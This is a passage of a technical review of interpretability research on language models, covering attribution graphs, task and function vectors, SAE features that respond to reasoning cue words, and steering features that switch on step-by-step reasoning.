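The graphs contain information about mistakes that the other methods missed, but the classifier is not a reliable checker. To catch 95% of the errors in arithmetic, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct steps.

The connections between nodes mattered least in identifying wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about these connections lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those about the features' strengths and influence lowered it to 88.3%.

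The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. One might expect better transfer if mistakes in different kinds of reasoning had a common cause, such as the failure of one general "reasoning" feature. The poor transfer is only weak evidence against such a feature, because the classifier received summary statistics that didn't identify which features were active. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and word problems, so the same statistics can be useful for both even though the patterns differ.

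In one case, Zhao and colleagues traced a mistake to a single feature. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 = 14, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98, although it should first have added the other 7. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually strong in the last layer. When they suppressed this feature, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

This example shows how much one feature can change a process without carrying it out. The feature was in the last layer, so it could directly affect only the next token, and the model calculated the products in later forward passes. The feature seems to have determined which step the model wrote next. This is a single example, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

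### Would any process look like this in a graph?

An attribution graph can only represent a process as parts and connections, so one could object that researchers find distributed processes because their method produces them.

Some properties of the graphs, including the number of steps, depend on the method, so the number of steps in a graph is a poor measure of the number of steps in the model. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features in the first layer.

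Dictionaries can also split something that the model treats as one thing into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. A general planning feature could have been split in the same way, into many features for planning in different contexts.

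Even if such a feature survived, it might not appear in the published diagrams. Graphs for addition contain many features that represent only that the text is about mathematics. Lindsey and colleagues call these features "boring" and leave them out of the diagrams, although the model needs them. A mode feature for doing arithmetic might look much the same. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss a process that starts when a feature switches off.

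But the method doesn't make every answer look like a chain of steps, since it shows the shortcut from Dallas to Austin as a direct connection. If the model had relied only on memory, the graph could have shown that connection and no path through Texas. The transcoder also isn't the only reason several units are needed, because a neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs can't recognise a sum in one step either.

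The interventions are better evidence than the graphs because Lindsey and colleagues made them in the original model. They predicted that replacing Texas with California would change the answer to "Sacramento", and this could have failed because nothing in the experiment guaranteed that answer. Effects on other features are less convincing because the procedure holds earlier parts of the model in place, which guarantees that some of these effects will agree with the graph.

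Merin's swaps between countries in Qwen2.5-7B also point to an intermediate step like the one in the Dallas graph, and this evidence doesn't depend on dictionaries.

The objection therefore mainly weakens the case against a shared feature that selects or starts a process, and has little effect on the case for intermediate results. A graph of one prompt is a poor place to look for such a feature, because it doesn't distinguish what the process requires in general from what that example requires. Researchers would do better to look for what activations have in common across many prompts that require the same operation on different inputs.

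## Operations that are encoded as a direction

In 2023, two research groups found vectors that make a language model perform a particular operation, such as giving the opposite of a word. They took these vectors from the model's activations on prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". A capable model continues this prompt with "slow" from the examples alone, an ability called in-context learning. When the researchers inserted the vector into the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model often still gave opposites. This is the best evidence so far that a single direction can represent something like a process.

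### Moving a task to another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson used the simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave a model several examples of a task, followed by an unrelated test word and an arrow, and recorded the activation vector at that arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model a new word and an arrow without examples, and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded vector. Because the vector came from a prompt with a different test word, it couldn't simply contain the answer. Across 18 tasks, models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

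In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the vector to particular attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples to make the task hard to infer, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they picked the ten with the largest effect across all tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task.

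When GPT-J was given no examples, adding this vector about a third of the way through the model raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. These figures include only questions the model could answer after seeing ten examples, so they measure how well the vector brings out an ability the model already has. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means" with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% with it.

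Some other part of the model must combine the antonym vector with the word to find the opposite, because adding the same vector to every word, as in the step from "king" to "queen", can't produce antonyms. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would lead back to the start, so v would have to be zero and couldn't change either word.

### Features that detect a task and features that call for it

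A function vector isn't necessarily a single feature in a sparse dictionary. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried to split such vectors into SAE features, mainly in the small model Gemma 1 2B. Passing a vector through the SAE gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. So they adjusted the features' strengths to preserve the vector's effect on the model's answers while penalising total strength. This removed about 70% of the active features without weakening the effect.

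Many of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, which are active just before the model has to produce an answer. About 90% of these features' activity on the example prompts was on the arrows. One was also active on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" had appeared. When they steered with single features, most features helped with only one task or with closely related ones. Some translation tasks shared a general translation feature and needed another feature to specify the language.

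They also found task-detection features, which are active on the answers in the examples, where a task has just been completed. Suppressing these features while holding attention patterns fixed usually weakened the matching task-execution features. The model therefore seems to detect the task in the examples and pass this information to the position where it has to answer. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes a similar process, in which each example contributes a small signal about the task and clearer examples have more influence.

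The name "task-execution feature" is misleading. The feature adds the same direction for "hot" as for "fast", so it encodes which operation to perform rather than performing it. It is also only one of many parts in the circuit. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only the later layers and still needed about 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, to recover 60% of the model's performance on a task.

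A feature that reliably indicates the task may not be an operation code. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could identify the task from the activations at almost any formatting token in a prompt, such as the "Q" before each question. But moving the activations from most of these tokens to a prompt without examples had almost no effect on the model's accuracy. The activation that transferred the task was usually at the colon just before the answer.

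### Swapping "opposite" for "synonym"

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small". They found separate groups of features for the operation, the word and the language, then swapped one group at a time. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features made the model give a synonym of "small". Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

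These swaps are stronger evidence that the model encodes the operation than an increase in accuracy would be, because each swap should change one part of the answer and leave the rest unchanged. If the antonym features had only represented the answer "large", replacing them with synonym features would not have been enough to produce a synonym of "small". The synonym features needed about four times their usual strength, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly such features act in an ordinary run. But the required strength was similar across languages, which suggests that the same operation features work in all of them.

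### The comparison with an instruction code

A computer's processor has circuits for adding, comparing and moving numbers. Each instruction in a program contains a short code that selects one of these operations. The code doesn't include the numbers, so the code for "add" is the same for 5 + 2 as for 6 + 3. The method for carrying a digit is built into the adding circuit, not the code.

The antonym direction seems to work much the same way. It is the same for every word, works in many contexts, and can be swapped for another operation's direction while the word stays the same. Todd and colleagues write that a function vector triggers a procedure but doesn't directly perform the task, and they compare it to a program's reference to one of its functions.

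Unlike a processor's codes, which are arbitrary, some function vectors also favour particular answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capital cities directly into word probabilities, the top words included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built a new vector to match only the 100 most likely words, and it achieved 58% accuracy on capitals, compared with 83% for the original. The same procedure achieved only 5% on antonyms, compared with 48%, so the antonym vector must contain something other than a list of likely answers.

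There is also a logical reason why favouring certain answers isn't enough. Suppose one vector makes a model pick the first item in a list and another makes it pick the last, and suppose each does so only by adding a fixed bonus to the score of every possible answer. Consider the lists "a, b, c" and "c, b, a". To pick the first item, a must beat c on the first list, and c must beat a on the second. If we add these two conditions, the bonuses cancel, leaving a requirement on the model's scores s before any bonus:

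s(a on "a, b, c") + s(c on "c, b, a") > s(c on "a, b, c") + s(a on "c, b, a")

Picking the last item requires the opposite inequality, so the two vectors can't both work this way. When Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of picking the last item, it picked the last item 95% of the time. When they inserted the vector for picking the first item, it picked the first item 78% of the time despite the examples. That is hard to explain unless the vector changes how later layers use the list.

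### Does the vector depend on the later layers?

If the direction only selects an operation that later layers carry out, it should stop working when it is inserted too late for those layers to use it. Todd and colleagues inserted the same vectors at different depths and found that their effect dropped sharply in late layers, as expected, since few layers remained to act on them.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, came closer to testing a damaged model. After inserting a vector into Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated how much each later attention head affected the right answer and zeroed the outputs of the top 10%. Accuracy fell far more than when they zeroed a random 10%. However, they chose these heads because the answer depended on them, so some drop is unsurprising. A better test would disable only the parts that find antonyms, then check whether the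 antonym vector fails while the vector for capital cities still works.

Their other results complicate the comparison with an instruction code. They trained each vector until the model gave the right answers, instead of extracting it from examples. In a middle layer, the trained vectors averaged 83% accuracy, compared with about 38% for extracted ones. Trained vectors also had some effect in late layers, where extracted ones mostly failed.

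But the late vectors seem to work differently. When converted directly into words, they gave ones related to the task, while the early vectors gave related words only after later layers had transformed the vectors. A vector trained for a late layer may therefore promote the answers themselves, leaving less for the remaining layers to do.

Yang, Cho and colleagues also found that when a model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, its later layers changed the vector in a mostly linear way. This fits the idea of fixed bonuses quite well. The vector could restrict the model to the words "positive" and "negative", and the review could determine which one it chose. For this task, the vector may specify the form of the answer more than how to find it.

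### Several steps, and tasks that one vector doesn't carry

Combining vectors is one way to make a model perform a two-step task. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They took the vector for naming the capital of the first country, subtracted the one for copying the first item and added the one for copying the last. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country, here Paris. It did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt gave ten examples of the task. The same method did badly on the antonym of the last word (7%, compared with 25% from examples) and on its French translation (6%, compared with 45%).

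Yang, Cho and colleagues added a trained vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum made the model turn "actor" into "actrice" more reliably than examples did. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result here, but for other operations it does. Reversing "cat" and then taking the first letter gives "t", while taking the first letter and then reversing it gives "c". Two vectors have the same sum in either order, so if the model can perform both sequences, something other than the sum must determine which one it follows.

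The order of the layers may determine the order in which a model carries out the steps of a task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, studied 15 two-step tasks, such as turning "fast" into "Slow" by finding the opposite and capitalising it. They blocked the model's access to the examples in its prompt from a chosen layer onwards. The model completed both steps when the blocking started late enough, but only one, often the first, when it started earlier. In an unmodified run, the intermediate answer, "slow", was most readable in the middle layers, before the final answer replaced it.

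They also tested whether an activation from a two-step task could make the model do either step alone. On average, it recovered 66% of the improvement that examples would have given. For the task with "fast", which combines antonyms and capitalisation, it recovered 92% for antonyms but only 24% for capitalisation. These figures use the best layer for each step separately, so they don't show that one vector at one layer contains the whole procedure.

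A model can also fail to combine two operations that it can perform separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions? (2025)* tested a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on two-step questions where it could do each step on its own. Depending on the task, it failed on 20–100% of these questions.

Li and colleagues tested longer answers in Gemma 3 models. When a prompt required a different operation for each word, the vector taken just before the answer mostly carried only the first operation. Representations of later operations formed at the commas before the later words, but inserting those representations alone wasn't enough to make the model perform the operations. The vector also worked poorly for some one-word answers. In tasks that required counting the colours or fruits among three words, it recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model achieved with 32 examples.

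Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found failures on tasks that look even simpler. They combined an operation with its reverse, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The table gives Llama 7B's accuracy with a single vector and with ten examples.

| Task | One direction, vector | Reverse, vector | Both directions, vector | Both directions, examples |
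|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| "Go" and "going" | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |

In the first task, the vector usually led to the right letter, but the model could not determine whether to use upper or lower case. Antonyms were an exception, with 73% accuracy from a vector and 83% from examples, even though that task also requires mapping "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot".

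Dong and colleagues' explanation is that a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified transformer they analyse, one example can teach only a mapping whose outputs all lie along one line. If such a mapping sends x to y and y back to x, then y must equal x or −x. This allows copying, and also antonyms if opposite words have roughly opposite vectors. But the theory can't fully explain real models, because taken literally it would also prevent one vector from producing both Paris and Rome. Real models do this easily by using what they have already learned.

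Alternatively, the model may have separate operations for capital and lowercase letters and select one only after processing the letter. There would then be no single instruction to extract from the examples.

*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation (2026)* describes training one vector to make Llama 3.1 8B perform up to nine tasks with no measurable loss of accuracy, so the number of tasks that fit in a vector doesn't seem to be the limit. Such a vector shows what the later layers can respond to, but the model may never produce anything like it on its own.

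### When the disagreement is about words

One could reply that people who say a direction represents an operation only mean that it selects the operation. A programmer who says a file contains an instruction to add doesn't mean that the file does the adding. Two researchers could agree that the antonym direction selects the operation and that later layers compute the antonym, but disagree about whether to call the direction "the antonym feature". They would still expect the same experimental results.

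Two researchers will expect different results from monitoring or suppressing a feature if only one of them thinks the operation can't happen without it. A network that always applies an operation to certain inputs doesn't need a signal to select it, so someone monitoring the feature could miss the operation. Suppressing the feature might also leave the ability intact, because other cues could still activate the same later circuits.

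If the direction contained the operation itself, inserting it could also help a model find opposites that it can't find even with examples, whereas a direction that only selects the operation should help little. We can't tell which is true from Todd and colleagues' main accuracy figures, because they leave out the questions that the model got wrong with examples.

The two views also suggest different places to look for the cause of a mistake. If a model gives "warm" as the opposite of "hot", its antonym feature might be normal and the fault might be in the layers that respond to it, or the model might have failed to select the operation. Comparing the feature's strength on right and wrong answers would help to distinguish these two causes.

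The existence of an antonym direction is only weak evidence that planning has a similar direction. Finding an antonym is a short operation that a model can complete in one forward pass, and many prompts require it in the same form. For a direction to select planning, the model would need a similarly reusable planning procedure. If the model uses different circuits to plan a rhyme and a proof, each kind of planning could have its own direction, or none.

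## Features that respond to the words that accompany reasoning

To find a direction for antonyms, researchers can write many prompts that require an antonym and little else. They can't isolate reasoning this way, so they usually compare text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, and look for features that are more active on the reasoning. But this method can also pick out cue features, which respond only to the words that accompany reasoning.

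### Selecting features by contrast

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared features in two small Pythia models as they worked on school mathematics problems with and without a chain of thought. Ma and colleagues made a broader comparison, between reasoning texts and ordinary texts. They took the reasoning texts from two collections of chains of thought, one about hard mathematics problems and one about more varied questions, and the ordinary texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other writing.

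They took 1,000 texts from each collection and recorded the highest strength each feature reached on each text. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning − average on ordinary text) / spread within the groups

The study kept the top 100 features in each of 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

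This ranking favours features that are active on many reasoning texts, even if they are sometimes active elsewhere. Suppose every feature has a strength of 1 when active, and backtracking occurs in 10% of the reasoning texts and none of the ordinary ones. A feature that detects backtracking perfectly then has a d of 0.1/0.21, or 0.47. A feature for the word "so" that is active on half of the reasoning texts and 10% of the ordinary ones has a d of 0.4/0.41, or 0.97. The word feature would probably rank in the top 100, but the backtracking feature might well not.

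A feature that tracks reasoning in general should rank highly on both collections of reasoning texts. But in the two Gemma 3 models, the collections' top-100 lists for a given layer shared only 11 to 32 features.

### Selecting features by vocabulary

Models trained to reason at length often write words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, with standard solutions to the same problems. They chose ten words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often and that seemed to indicate reasoning.

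They then scored every feature in an SAE trained on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model:

score = (share of activity near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. A feature's share is its average strength divided by the total for all features. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all of them. A feature that responds equally to two of the words has an H of 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its value. The score therefore penalises features that detect a single word, but a feature for general hesitant phrasing could still score very high.

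Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 features with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. When they steered with each one on a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point for 9 features. For 29 it stayed about the same or fell by up to 2 points, and for the other 8 it fell by up to 4 points.

They tested the nine best features, and one that shortened the model's reasoning, on two more benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%. Chance could explain much of the gain, because it amounts to four problems and is the best result from ten features.

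Even a real gain wouldn't show that the feature does any reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing the marker that ends a model's reasoning with the word "wait" substantially raised accuracy on AIME-style problems. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" could raise accuracy in the same way. But this explanation doesn't fit the feature with the largest AIME gain very well, because steering with it slightly shortened the model's reasoning on all three benchmarks.

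Galichin and colleagues also looked for their 46 features in Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of the reasoning model they studied. Only 4% of the features had a close match when they trained the SAE further on the base model's activations on reasoning text, compared with 51–60% when they used the reasoning model's activations on reasoning text. A simple detector for the word "wait" should have appeared in both models, since both process the word. However, training a model to reason could also change the direction that represents "wait", because a check is now likely to follow the word. The comparison suggests that the features depend on training the model to reason, but it doesn't show what the features do.

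### Inserting the words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues used several dictionaries, including one that Galichin and colleagues had trained. But they chose their candidate features with a contrastive method, so they didn't specifically test the 46 features.

For each candidate feature, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active in reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into ordinary 64-token passages and measured how much more active the feature became. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the passage, and counted the one with the largest effect.

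The table gives the range across layers and text collections. A "noticeable" effect is an increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations, and a "large" one is at least 0.8.

| Model | Features with a noticeable effect | Features with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
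| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted words activate 45–90% of the candidate features in the three main models (the first three in the table), though many of these effects are small. Individual words explain much of what the features respond to in Gemma 3 4B, but relatively little in the two Gemma 2 models.

Even where inserting the words has a large effect, it may not account for the whole response to reasoning text. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting them raised the average strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few very strong responses seem to explain why the averages are so close.

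### Counterexamples written by a language model

In the main configurations, 364 features showed no noticeable effect. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them with the language model Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, they gave Gemini texts that activated it and had the model propose what pattern the feature was detecting. Gemini then wrote ordinary passages containing that pattern and paraphrased reasoning texts to avoid it.

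An ordinary passage counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as one if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and usually needed only one or two rounds.

None of the 248 features passed, nor did any of the 117 from the other three models. Many responded to stock phrases for announcing a plan. One activated equally strongly on "First, I need to" whether the writer was about to analyse a question or wipe a table. Another seemed to respond to words such as "cube", "rectangle" and "accurately", and activated on a description of a sculpture.

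These examples are good evidence against reading the features as detectors of reasoning. The count of zero is less informative, because the procedure looked for a few failures and didn't measure how often each feature failed. Gemini also made the final judgment about the same features it had been used to find evidence against.

### Steering the same features

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three top-ranked features in layer 22, adding each at twice the highest strength it reached on reasoning text. They tested the model on AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

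| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these results as "minimal changes or slight degradations". That fits feature 578, but steering feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by nearly two-thirds, to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%. The lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, so the steering probably disrupted its writing in general.

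The result is therefore poor evidence that the features have no role in reasoning, just as the gains Galichin and colleagues found are poor evidence that their features have one. Both groups used the same steering formula at the same strength, but with different models and features.

### A theorem about cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why an SAE would learn features for the words that accompany reasoning and not for the reasoning itself. They model the activation on a reasoning text as having two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction and strength. The other is everything else about the reasoning, which is spread over many directions and varies from text to text. They also assume that the dictionary already contains all the correct directions and that these are orthogonal.

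The SAE's loss then separates into one small problem per direction. If the true strength along a direction is x, the best strength z for the SAE to report is the one that minimises

(x − z)² + λz

where λ is the sparsity penalty. The minimum is at z = x − λ/2, or at zero if x is smaller than λ/2. (Negative strengths shrink towards zero in the same way.) With a penalty of 0.5, every strength loses 0.25. A cue of strength 1 keeps 0.75, which is 56% of its energy, meaning its squared strength.

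Suppose the spread-out part also has a total energy of 1, divided among 16 directions. The typical strength along each direction is 1/√16, or 0.25. The penalty just cancels this, so only directions that happen to be stronger than usual remain. With 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1, and only about one direction in 80 exceeds the threshold on any given text.

The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the energy that the SAE recovers. An exact formula in the proof gives much lower values:

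| Directions | Typical strength along each | Upper limit on energy recovered | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

The SAE thus captures the cue and almost nothing else, even though both parts had the same energy and the dictionary contained every direction. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the few largest strengths.

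However, this conclusion depends heavily on the model of the spread-out part. Its strength along each direction is random and averages zero, so by construction the cue is the only direction that all reasoning texts share. If reasoning also had a shared direction of strength 1, the same calculation would apply, and the SAE would give it a value of 0.75, the same as the cue.

Even without a sparsity penalty, the SAE in this model would have no feature that is consistently active when the model reasons. It would recover the spread-out part completely, but each of the 100 strengths would be positive on half of the texts and negative on the other half.

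The theorem also assumes that the energy is spread thinly on every text. Suppose instead that each problem uses only 4 of the 100 directions, each at strength 0.5. The SAE would reduce each strength to 0.25 and recover 25% of the energy. A dictionary could then contain useful features for particular steps or kinds of problem, but none for reasoning as a whole.

The theorem therefore shows how a search for reasoning features could find cue features instead if reasoning has no common direction. It provides no evidence about whether reasoning has one, which is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized and don't present it as a full account of how SAEs learn.

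### Was the model reasoning at all?

The experiments gave the models little opportunity to reason, because Ma and colleagues cut off each chain of thought after 64 tokens. The chains that Galichin and colleagues measured often ran to thousands of tokens. Backtracking would be rare in the first 64 tokens. They usually restate the problem or announce a plan, which may be why so many of the features respond to "First, I need to".

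They also gave the model only the chain of thought, without the question. In the mathematics collection, other models had written the chains of thought. Without the question, it is harder for a model to work out the next step as it reads. The selection could easily have missed a feature that is active mainly when the model solves a problem itself.

The paraphrases raise a different problem, because some of them removed the reasoning along with the wording. In one original text, the writer works out that a problem about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives away 4, calls for subtraction. In the paraphrase, the writer calls it basic arithmetic and then says to subtract. The arithmetic is the same, but the writer no longer works out which operation to use, so a feature for choosing an operation should be less active. Another supposed paraphrase is only a statement that background information helps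 AI systems interpret ambiguous queries.

Some of the "non-reasoning" passages, however, do contain reasoning. In one, a prisoner needs to hide before the guards return, and plans to reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. Another describes working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf from the position of its holes. Ma and colleagues include deliberative planning in their definition of reasoning, so a planning feature should be active on the prisoner passage.

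These cases weaken the evidence against some individual features, but many counterexamples are much less ambiguous. For example, describing a sculpture does not require planning. Several features also failed to activate on paraphrases that did keep the steps of a calculation.

### Would an accepted feature pass the same tests?

Inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into an unrelated passage would presumably activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This wouldn't count against the claim that the feature represents the bridge, because such a feature is supposed to respond to mentions of it. The insertion test is therefore harder to pass for claims about processes than for claims about topics. This seems fair, because a text can contain the word "therefore" without containing an inference.

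The paraphrase test is easier to apply to both reasoning features and ordinary content features. If content features also stopped activating whenever the wording changed, we would learn little about reasoning from the reasoning features' failure. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives some reason to think that content features stay active. It compares the SAE features active on English sentences and on Russian paraphrases in Gemma 3 27B, and reports enough overlap to conclude that features encode meaning that stays largely the same across language and script.

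But this comparison concerns whole sets of features. A set can overlap well even if many of its features fail, while Ma and colleagues rejected individual features after three failures of each kind. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on text in several languages and on photographs, so it would probably survive many paraphrases, but it might not activate on a few that describe the bridge without naming it. Running the full procedure on 100 accepted content features would show how strict the procedure is. Selecting candidates from a dictionary of random directions would be another useful control.

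### Features that are both cue and process

The criteria also exclude a feature that responds to the word "wait" and helps the model backtrack, because activating on "Please wait by the entrance" is enough to disqualify it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't rule out features that mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

Suppression experiments don't easily separate the two roles. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing each of three features with high total activity on reasoning also damaged the model's ability to produce formal output. Suppressing one of them made the answers longer and more repetitive, and reduced the variety of words by 63%. The paper concludes that reasoning and formatting aren't handled by independent modules. However, suppressing any very active feature might cause widespread damage,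 whatever its role.

A more direct approach changes the wording and the internal state separately. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for sentences in which a model proposes an answer partway through its reasoning. In one condition, the researchers replaced the sentence with one that sounded uncertain about the same answer, or added such a sentence after it. In another, they left the text alone and steered the model along a confidence direction, only at the sentence's last token. Steering changed the probability of backtracking more reliably than changing the text did.

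This suggests that backtracking depends on an internal state that the written words only partly express. But the direction isn't an SAE feature, and the main measure was the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word. The researchers also recorded whether the model soon ended its reasoning, which is closer to measuring a change in behavior.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features that make the model more likely to write the keywords of a particular strategy, rather than features that are active on those words. Of the selected features, 61% in one model and 52% in another controlled the strategy, which was better than selection with the score from Galichin and colleagues. Steering could also redirect a model from a wrong path to a correct one, and the published abstract reports a gain of 7 percentage points in accuracy.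 A feature that promotes certain words can therefore change how a model approaches a problem, possibly because those words become part of the model's input once it has written them.

### Looking at more than one token

An ordinary SAE works on one token position at a time, which may be why it finds so many features for words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, respond to Ma and colleagues by training SAEs on the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They looked in Qwen3.5-9B for features for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, they chose one feature and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded.

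A language model then rewrote each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the usual cue words, and the other kept some of these words in a passage with no such reasoning. Without the cue words, the passage-level feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the token-level features detected under 5%, no better than their rate on ordinary documents.

The comparison somewhat favours the passage-level SAEs. The rewrites removed words that had activated the token-level features, and the passages without reasoning kept some of those words. The comparison included no equivalent test for any triggers that passage-level features might have, such as typical events in stories about a change of plan.

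The overall scores are also less impressive than the result for backtracking. Wang and colleagues average how often a feature detects reasoning without cues and how often it ignores cues without reasoning. A feature that is never active would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning and ignore all the cues. Across the five kinds of reasoning, the two token-level SAEs scored 47% and 26%. Wang and colleagues trained one type of passage-level SAE with four settings, and report scores of 59–64% for three of them.

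Another approach is to give each step of a chain of thought its own sparse description. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports that a three-layer network can use these descriptions to predict whether a step is correct, with at least 10% higher accuracy than always guessing the more common answer. The network takes all the features as input, so this result doesn't identify any single feature for correct reasoning.

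The backtracking feature that Wang and colleagues found is the best candidate so far for a feature that responds to a kind of reasoning across different wordings. It responds to backtracking in passages that the model reads, many of which could be about people who change their plans. By the same standard as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it is a topic feature for backtracking. Researchers could test whether it does more by suppressing it while the model continues a solution with a planted mistake, and checking whether the model corrects the mistake less often.

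## Features that switch a way of reasoning on

He et al. looked for features that make a model start working in steps even when the prompt tells it not to, rather than features that respond to written reasoning. Their results are the best evidence so far for mode features.

### One feature at the first token

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K under two prompts, one asking for the answer without explanation (direct prompting) and the other asking for step-by-step reasoning. They recorded which SAE features were active just before the model wrote its first token, and listed the features whose average strength differed most between the two prompts. Then they steered with each listed feature on training problems and kept those that reliably improved the answers.

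For the main test, they used new problems and the direct prompt, and steered only at the first generated token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Features steered | Direct | Direct with steering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
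| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Only the Llama results come from a single feature. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with random features from the same layer gave 26.1% on average, so steering with an arbitrary feature doesn't have this effect. But a cruder method did almost as well in that model: adding the average difference between its activations under the two prompts raised accuracy to 68.4%. The same method had no effect in Qwen3 4B and reached only 16.2% in Gemma 3 4B.

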